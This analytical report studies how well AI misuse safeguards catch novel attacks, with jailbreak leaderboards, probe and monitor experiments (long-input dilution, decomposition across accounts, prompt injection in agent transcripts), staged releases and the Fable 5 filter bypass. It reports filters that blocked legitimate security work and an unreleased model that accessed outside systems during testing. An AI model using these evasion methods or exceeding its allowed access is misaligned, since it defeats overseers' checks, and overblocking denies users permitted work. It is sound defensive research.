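Another automated ranking suggests that a company's results can change a lot in a few months. F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last, which broadly supports FAR.AI's result. A later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards, or the new model may just be better at resisting the kinds of attack in this test.

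The same problem will affect FAR.AI's next results. FAR.AI responsibly gave the companies an unredacted report so that they could fix the weaknesses. But if a later model resists the same attacks, its developer may have patched those attacks without making the safeguards much better against others, so FAR.AI will need new attacks to test whether the safeguards have improved more generally.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer public comparison, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, using both single prompts and conversations. For chemical weapons, one attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after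 about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, chemical and biological safeguards also weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests.

### Why the weakest model matters

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try another company's model, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the available model with the weakest safeguards. The attacker's cost for a given harmful task is the lowest cost of breaking any model that can do it. If all four models in the leaderboard can do the task, that cost is about $58 by FAR.AI's simple average, and it would not change even if Anthropic made Fable a hundred times harder to break. Switching companies also makes detection harder, because the first company sees only the failed attempts.

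The counter-argument is that models differ in how much they can help an attacker. If only Fable and Sol can do the task, Grok's weak safeguards don't help the attacker. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied to FAR.AI that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the results therefore aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety. Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

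A draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum builds this counter-argument into its scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the most important score is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other models and tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero for capability gain, however easily it works. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it also means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak on another company's model, because the same help is already available elsewhere. If every company treated its own jailbreaks as unimportant for that reason, none would fix them.

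How far each argument applies depends on how much the models differ in dangerous abilities, which FAR.AI didn't measure. In July, F5 Labs (2026) found that recent flagship models had fairly similar overall capability scores, while their security scores ranged from 16 to 93. For ordinary tasks, that favours FAR.AI's argument. But overall scores can hide a large lead in one skill, and the strongest model may be far ahead in a dangerous one. Mythos Preview, for example, was far better than its predecessor at exploiting Firefox flaws.

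The model with the weakest safeguards may not be on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because it covers only models that companies run on their own servers. F5 Labs gave GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, a capability score within a few points of Opus 4.8's but a security score of only 47. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer also avoids the developer's account monitoring.

For the models that companies do host, FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say companies can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several developers already use, including separate filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require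 the standard when they buy AI systems. Failing it is good evidence that a company has neglected available protections. Because the test uses a fixed set of attacks, a model that passes could still be vulnerable to others.

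## Experiments with attacks a monitor has not seen before

A controlled experiment can measure how much less protection a monitor provides against attacks that differ from those in its training data. Researchers keep some attacks out of training and then test the monitor on them. They can leave out a whole family of attacks, test on attacks that appeared after training, make the input much longer, or spread the harm over many harmless-looking requests.

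The most useful result is how much recall falls between known and new attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. If the rate isn't fixed, a monitor can seem to keep its recall on new attacks just because it flags more of everything. These results could replace the invented figures in the earlier calculation, where a monitor caught 99% of known attacks and 40% of new ones.

Many studies instead report AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC covers all thresholds at once, a monitor can have a high AUC and still fail at the strict thresholds that a public service needs. Suppose 5% of harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one, and the other 95% score lower. The AUC is then 0.95, but the monitor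 can't catch any harmful conversation without also flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

### Leaving one kind of attack out

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A probe on the open model Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when tested the usual way, on new examples from the same datasets it was trained on. When Fomin instead left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

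The results for single datasets are easier to interpret. The Mosscap dataset consists entirely of attempts to extract secret information such as a password. The probe caught 99.5% of them when it had trained on other examples from Mosscap and 79.4% when it hadn't. The false-positive rate on ordinary emails from the company Enron also rose, from 0.8% to 17.4%, when Fomin left the Enron emails out of training. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples, but those differences probably don't fully explain such large changes. A business whose normal traffic looks unlike the training data could therefore get far more false alarms than the developer found in testing.

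The probe may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to classify their prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed the features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC hardly changed, so this explanation remains unproven. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

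It is also hard to predict which unfamiliar attacks a probe will miss. On Llama, the probe caught 91% of one unseen collection of plainly harmful requests and only 43% of another. The Llama probe caught 99% of an unseen set of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

Monitors can do much better in a narrow field. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The experiment left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. Each test included roughly 1,000 harmless prompts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the false-positive rate. An unseen family was probably easier to recognise because all four families have the same target, which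 is not true of misuse in general.

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier on types of jailbreak that were held out of its training data one at a time. The more distinct a jailbreak's strategy was, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. Holding out one type is therefore an easier test if similar types stay in the training data.

### Testing on later attacks, and retraining

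Testing a monitor on attacks that appeared after it was trained comes closer to a developer's real situation, because nobody chooses which attacks to leave out of training. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

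Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the original detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the retrained one missed 0.3%. The detector labelled each week's new prompts itself, and the team trained it on those labels. This worked as well as retraining on correct labels from people.

Self-labelling works only if attacks change slowly. If the detector mistakes a new technique for harmless traffic, it will then train on that wrong label. The attacks in this dataset did change slowly. The researchers made about 3,000 of them by combining 76 jailbreak prompts from one website, sampled according to popularity, with different harmful questions. The study also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. The small rise in misses is therefore good evidence about popular jailbreaks from 2023, but little evidence of how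 well the detector would catch an expert attacking today's best-protected models.

To catch completely new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second monitor that looks for the effect of a jailbreak. When a model gives a harmful answer, software separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions. If the model answers enough of those too, the prompt is probably a general jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some unfamiliar attacks that the detector had missed. It can only detect an attack after the attack has worked at least once.

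Once a developer has found a new attack, a few examples may be enough to defend against it. In the tests in *Rapid Response* (2024), both the original jailbreaks and variants the defence had not seen succeeded less often as the defence received more examples. Simple filters that match text patterns or measure similarity to past attacks did noticeably worse on the variants than safety classifiers that had the examples in their prompt or training data. In a real case of retraining after a discovery, Anthropic trained its new classifier of June 2026 against a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. Retraining shortens the time that a new attack keeps working, but it can't prevent the first use because somebody has to find the first examples.

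### Very long inputs

A change in input length alone can make a monitor fail. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among large amounts of code, in inputs of up to about a million tokens.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each scoring +5, and the probe flags any average above zero. Alone, the request averages +5. If the user adds 999,900 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the average falls to about −1, and the probe misses the request. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still averages over the whole input.

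The team's main fix was to average only within ten-token windows and use the highest average as the score, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. The table shows the results for some of the monitors.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Harmless very long inputs flagged | Attacks over several messages missed | Automatically rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
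| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 36% |
| New probe with ten-token windows | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 42% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% | 21% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

Training on long inputs worked about as well as the new design but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe that used single tokens caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82% of harmless inputs, because among a million tokens there are many chances for one to look suspicious.

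Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short inputs and did not hold the false-positive rate fixed across these tests. On long inputs, the new probe's false-positive rate was 1.2% and the attention probe's was 0%, so the table can't show how much of the improvement would remain at equal rates.

The new design helped much less against the other two kinds of attack. It missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several messages, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more of both, but it raised more false alarms on harmless questions about security. The researchers conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

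### When in a conversation a monitor should act

In a long task, the timing of a monitor's warning also matters, because a warning that comes after an agent has emailed stolen data is too late to prevent the leak. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built their October 2026 benchmark around this problem. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work.

The benchmark covers two threats, decomposition attacks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent will follow it as if the user had given it. Of the transcripts, 1,165 contain decomposition attacks or comparable harmless tasks, 582 contain attacks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, and 1,644 end with the agent refusing. The remaining 2,828 contain injected instructions, which the agent follows in about two-thirds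 of cases. Gemma 4, an openly available Google model, completed all the transcripts, including the made-up tool results.

The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen used general language models with different prompts, and three used models built as safety filters. The set-ups differed in how much of the transcript the monitor read and in whether it judged the agent's actions or looked for signs of a harmful goal in the requests and other text. The following table covers four set-ups, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%. "On time" means the first flag fell within what the paper calls the harm window.

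| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Flagged at all | Flagged on time | Injection: AUC | Flagged at all | Flagged on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message; judges the action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Everything so far; judges the content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Everything so far; judges the action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
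| Passages selected by a first model; a second model judges them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor that judged the agent's actions worked against both decomposition and injection attacks with the same prompt, although the researchers had not trained it on either. This is encouraging for detecting new attacks, because an agent has to do something harmful wherever the instruction comes from. A monitor that judged content did slightly better on decomposition but little better than chance on injection.

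The benchmark's definition of "harmless" explains much of that collapse. A transcript counts as harmless if the agent reads the planted instruction and ignores it. Both classes therefore contain the malicious text, and a monitor that reacts to the text can't tell them apart. The AUC of 0.52 measures only how well the monitor separates successful injections from failed ones, though an operator might still want to know about failed attempts.

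The harm window starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it takes the action that completes the overall goal. In one example transcript, with messages numbered from 0 to 71, a user asks an agent to research an invented company, draft an email that tricks employees into giving up their passwords, and open an email account. At message 25, the agent commits to sending the email. It then collects the passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67, it says it will send financial data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does so.

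The window for an on-time first flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 1, where the agent announces a web search, is too early. So is one at message 14, where the agent writes the email, because a draft does no damage until someone sends it. A first flag at message 71 is too late. The measure gives full credit for a first flag at message 67, although the employees have lost their passwords by then.

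All the monitors were poor at timing their flags for decomposition attacks. Even the best flagged the attack on time in only half of the harmful transcripts, and nearly all its errors were flags raised too early. When the researchers also counted flags raised up to four messages before the window as on time, the share on time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five set-ups they examined. They also chose thresholds using the same data they used to report the results. With thresholds chosen in advance, the share on time for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

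Early flags are a less serious failure for misuse than these scores suggest. In the phishing example, a flag on message 24, where the user tells the agent to send the email, counts as early even though it would stop the email from going out. The separate test on harmless transcripts already measures the disruption to honest users' work that worries Pramod and colleagues. A better objection is that an early flag gives a human reviewer less evidence. Many of the early flags the researchers inspected were on preparatory steps, which an innocent user might also request.

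On most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives, but a refused request can still be useful evidence for a developer looking for malicious customers.

The allowed false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a public service. Anthropic's production classifiers flagged 0.05% of real traffic, a share 200 times smaller. The benchmark also has too few harmless transcripts to measure how well the monitors would detect decomposition attacks at a realistic false positive rate. It has only 583 for that threat, so a single false alarm is already a rate of about 0.2%.

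The harm window is somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus 5 labeled where the harm began in the decomposition transcripts, and a model from another company agreed on the exact message in 27 of the 40 transcripts it checked.

### Harm spread across accounts

The Oxford monitors could read a whole conversation, but an attacker can divide a task so that no single conversation contains all of it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who use AI to get remote jobs under false identities. The provider had to compare many users' requests to recognise the scheme.

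Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, measured how much recall a monitor loses when an attacker spreads a task over several accounts. They simulated these attacks using difficult hacking exercises. At the same modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught essentially every decomposition attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

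The team then built a monitor that compares accounts during the attack. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to an attack. This last step is rarely needed, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the standard monitor.

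The researchers mixed the attacks into simulated harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, and the standard monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The standard monitor did much better here than in the first experiment, so the 20% shouldn't be compared directly with these figures.

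Comparing accounts clearly helped, but only moderately, and real misuse is far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 150,000 false alarms a day. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, according to the paper.

Six of the paper's authors then red-teamed successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests. They made more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs and found that the system sometimes split one attack between groups. It also kept ambiguous requests in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems.

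The red-teamers also found that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch. People searching for a jailbreak tried variations of the same idea, often from different accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated. This is a promising way to detect a new technique, because the attempts resemble each other even though they may look nothing like the training data. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an automated search that defeated the best-defended systems. The way to defend against such a search is to monitor many requests together.

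An attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the requests can still hide much of the evidence, and Brown and colleagues say their monitor doesn't solve the problem. Similar requests may also come from unrelated people. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the good results for this kind of monitoring come from tests in which the monitor could see the history across which the attackers shared their answers.

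## Trying safeguards on real users before a stronger model is released

Most of the tests described so far use attacks that researchers wrote or collected. A staged release also lets a developer see how well its safeguards work on real users. In 2026 Anthropic tried two forms of staged release, a public trial on a weaker model and a limited release of the strong one.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

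In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, with new filters against prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing those skills further during training. Anthropic said that lessons from real use of these filters would help it work towards broadly releasing models as capable as Mythos.

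Holding back the stronger model also had the drawback that most defenders could not use it. In early June, Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. But Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that 200 organisations barely make a difference to the industry. He thought defenders could keep pace with attackers only if every defender could use such a model on their own systems.

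Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June, about two months after Opus 4.7. It had filters for offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber filters.

In its posts about Fable 5's launch and return to service in July, Anthropic gives no figures for what it learned from Opus 4.7's users. At launch, Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

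The system card for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes one use of this traffic. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many of those the filters for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer. The test measures only false alarms, because the sample was supposed to contain no attacks that the filters could miss.

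Results from Opus 4.7 would in any case apply only partly to Fable 5. Anthropic extended the filters to cover more kinds of requests, and probes must be retrained for each model. It also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before Fable's launch. Anthropic's automated red-teamer had far less success against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.7, so the safeguards tried on Opus 4.7 users were considerably weaker than those Anthropic relied on in June.

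### What happened to false alarms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with very broad filters and then narrowed them:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Blocks and false alarms | Evidence on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 released with broad filters | Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions | Red-teaming before release |
| July | New classifier against one reported technique | More false alarms in routine coding | Technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
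| August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing | Filter still "generally" triggers on harmful content |
| September | Fable 5.1 with revised cyber filters | About 60% fewer cyber false alarms expected in Claude Code | Full marks on a fixed test set; about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker |

The June figure comes from Anthropic's launch post. If serious misuse is anywhere near as rare as one session in a million, nearly all the interrupted sessions belonged to honest users. Anthropic's false-positive figures leave out some of this disruption, because the company means to block high-risk work such as penetration testing even when a professional is doing it.

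An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are interrupted most. If 3% of sessions were about security or biology and the filters interrupted all of them, the average would still be well under 5%, but the model would be useless for those subjects.

SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic later classified secure coding as benign when it published its categories of cyber requests, so blocking those requests was a mistake by the company's own standard.

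Developers learn much more from live use about false alarms than about missed attacks. Users complain about false alarms, so developers hear of them quickly, but someone who gets past a filter has every reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic made its first large correction in biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described a narrower filter. The company rewrote the rules that define harmful content, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly get through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stay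 blocked because they are dual-use.

This trade-off affects protection against novel attacks. At launch, an attacker with a new technique still had to make a biology request look unrelated to biology. Now it may be enough to make the request look like a harmless biology question, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Even an honest request can be hard to classify as harmless or dangerous. For example, researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

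Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, should see around 60% fewer cyber false positives. The improvement since launch may be smaller if that figure is measured from after July, when a new classifier increased false positives in routine coding. For example, if there were 100 false positives a day at launch and 150 after the July change, a 60% cut from 150 would leave 60, which is 40% fewer than at launch.

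Anthropic had also changed its rules to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model's filters still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. When a developer allows requests it used to block, the number of blocks falls even if the classifier is no better at telling defenders from attackers.

### Whether more attacks got through

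These reductions in blocks can't show whether missed attacks increased. Suppose the original biology filter flagged 1,000 requests a day, one of them from someone trying to make a weapon. If the new filter lets through 850 of the legitimate requests, fallbacks fall by 85.0%, or by 85.1% if it also lets through the dangerous one.

For biology, Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate in its August post. There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every request in a fixed set of harmful requests, and the automated attacker that changes its approach when blocked made about as much progress against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic therefore seems to have reduced false alarms without losing much protection against attacks like these.

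But these tests were run in the laboratory, not in live use, and they provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 1,000 examples would be compatible with a miss rate of about 0.3% on similar attacks, and the rate on different attacks could be much higher. The automated attacker is a better test because it adapts, but, as with Fable 5, the filters may have been trained on similar attacks.

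Outside testers at Trajectory Labs found a different weakness in about 74 hours of attacking Fable 5.1. They got no complete exploit from that model alone, but in four sessions they produced a working one by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and getting the critical parts from a second, less capable model. Anthropic doesn't treat the individual answers as filter failures, and it expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable's help.

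The result is still relevant to narrower filters. When a developer permits a new kind of request, attackers can also use it to assemble an attack from permitted pieces. Such attacks could become easier even if recall on single requests stayed at 100%.

A developer could check whether missed attacks rise in live use by reviewing a random sample of the traffic that its filter let through. On the hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them dangerous, a monitor with 95% recall misses one dangerous conversation every two days. A reviewer who checked 5% of the passed traffic and made no mistakes would find one missed case every 40 days on average. If a narrower filter doubled the misses, the reviewer would find one every 20 days. Telling these two rates apart would take many months, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than four weeks after the biology update.

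Comparing the old and new filters directly would be much faster. If both score the same traffic, any attack that only the old one catches must be among the requests on which they disagree. In the biology example, reviewers would need to read about 850 requests a day, or a sample of them, instead of searching all the traffic. The comparison would show what protection the developer lost by reducing the blocks, but it wouldn't reveal attacks that both filters miss.

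### Silent trials on real traffic

Developers can make this comparison with a shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The new classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything, so the developer learns how often it would interrupt users before it blocks anyone by mistake.

Another advantage is that attackers learn nothing from a silent classifier, because it doesn't block them. The developer can therefore see how it scores their normal methods, but not how they would adapt once blocking began. If an older filter is still active, it also cuts some conversations short, so the new classifier can't score what the attacker would have tried next.

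In Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tests, which used samples of user traffic, a language model decided which of the scored requests were harmful. If an attacker's cover story leads that model to label an attack as defensive, the test counts a filter's correct block as a false alarm. If the developer then retrains the filter to let such sessions through, its reported false-alarm rate improves but its protection gets worse.

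How the sample is chosen can also hide attacks. For its tests on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. This is a sensible way to collect relevant cases, but the sample would probably leave out any attack the probes didn't recognise.

A silent trial differs from a safeguard that acts without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard of this kind, which changed how the model handled some AI research questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised it and noted on 11 June, two days after the launch, that Anthropic had replaced it with a classifier like those in the other areas. Hidden interventions damage trust and also deprive the developer of useful complaints, because users can't report false alarms they don't notice.

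### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

Anthropic can use its trusted-access programmes to permit some of the high-risk work that it blocks on Fable. Professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for security work and to the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards only in the relevant field.

The programmes opened up gradually. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. According to MacRumors, these partners had to be American companies and individuals. Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 to its cyber programme soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* later invited security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2 and three other models.

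Anthropic restricts what people can do with the model as well as who can use it. All its enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, to scan their code for vulnerabilities and get suggested fixes, which a person then reviews. This doesn't give them open-ended access to the model.

Trusted access can make the public filters more useful. Suppose 10,000 honest professionals and 10 attackers ask a public model for exploit work. If 9,000 of the professionals move to a verified programme, the share of attackers among the rest rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 100. The developer can then block such requests while turning away fewer honest users, and a human reviewer has far fewer harmless cases to read. This only works if the attackers can't pass the verification check.

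If an attacker gets in, perhaps with a stolen login, the developer has already lifted some of the filters that might have stopped them. Vetting a customer doesn't screen each request its staff later make. Monitoring therefore matters more in these programmes, but it is harder because honest members make many requests that would look suspicious from anyone else.

OpenAI also combines a public model with wider access for approved security work. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT subscribers over the following days, according to its launch announcement. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI allowed several weeks for the similar roll-out of GPT-6 Cyber in November.

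A few days with selected organisations may be enough to find software faults and obvious over-blocking, but is far too short to learn much about rare misuse. OpenAI therefore had to rely mostly on its tests before release for evidence that Astra's filters would stop attackers.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was tightening controls on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. Those controls are mainly a response to models acting on their own, so they provide little evidence about whether OpenAI would catch a customer misusing Astra.

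### How much real users reveal about new attacks

A small group of users is unlikely to include an attacker, even without vetting. Suppose each of Glasswing's 200 partners gave 1,000 employees access, and one person in a million in the general population would attempt serious misuse. A random group of 200,000 people would have an 82% chance of containing no such person, and vetting should raise that chance.

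A public trial on a weaker model has many more users, but it may attract the wrong mixture of attacks. Suppose 100 attackers use known methods and 10 have new ones. Of the first group, 80 are willing to attack the weaker model, but only one of the second group is, because the others are saving their techniques for something better. If the monitor catches 99% of known attacks and 40% of new ones, as in the earlier example, the results are:

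| | Known attacks | New attacks | Overall recall | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on the weaker model | 80 | 1 | 98.3% | 1.4 |
| Release of the stronger model | 100 | 10 | 93.6% | 7 |

The number of misses rises fivefold although the monitor is the same. Most of the increase comes from new attacks that the developer had almost no chance to observe during the trial.

This argument assumes that attackers will wait for the stronger model, but some may not. An attacker who expects it to have similar filters could practise on the weaker model first. The developer might then see new techniques early, but the attacker would also have time to learn how the filters behave before the stronger model is released. Anthropic's testers used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, so attackers could plausibly do the same.

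The best argument for live trials is that real users do things no test designer thought of. Even a trial that attracts few skilled attackers can reveal unexpected uses and combinations of requests. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and used the findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes to more kinds of high-risk behavior. The accounts provided examples of real attacker behavior that red-teamers might not have come up with. But Anthropic had caught all 832, so the updated classifiers and probes may mostly get better at recognising similar users.

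Outside researchers also start testing as soon as a model is public. Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age that when he tried multi-step exploitation work with Fable 5 on its first day, Opus 4.8 took over every turn (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*). In the same article, Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger predicted that the safeguards wouldn't stop even a lazy adversary. O'Reilly's test is evidence against that prediction, at least for long hacking tasks, but one researcher's early result is much weaker evidence of what a patient attacker could do with an unfamiliar technique.

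The Amazon researchers' technique that led to July's new classifier emerged within days of general release. Anthropic's pre-launch testing had apparently not led it to block the technique. This is a good example of an unplanned attempt leading to a new filter, although it came from researchers, not criminals, and only after the stronger model was public.

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. A developer could open a similar programme while testing its safeguards on a weaker model, and pay well for techniques that would probably also work on the next model. That would give at least some people with a new technique a reason to reveal it early, though probably not those who plan to use it.

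## What recorded misuse and bypasses show about detection

Some attacks and bypasses become public after a model is released. Useful points of comparison are who noticed the attack, how long that took, what had already happened by then, and what the company changed afterwards. Who noticed matters most for novel attacks, because if outsiders had to report one, the developer's own monitor may not have recognised it.

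### How the Fable 5 bypass came to light

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with broad filters against offensive security work. By 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House that people could get past the filters, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. It is unclear whether researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, tested the model on their own initiative, though Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

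The most detailed public description of the researchers' work is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic showed her the research paper privately, and she appears to be the only outside expert who read it. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Anthropic says that in one case Fable produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

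Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

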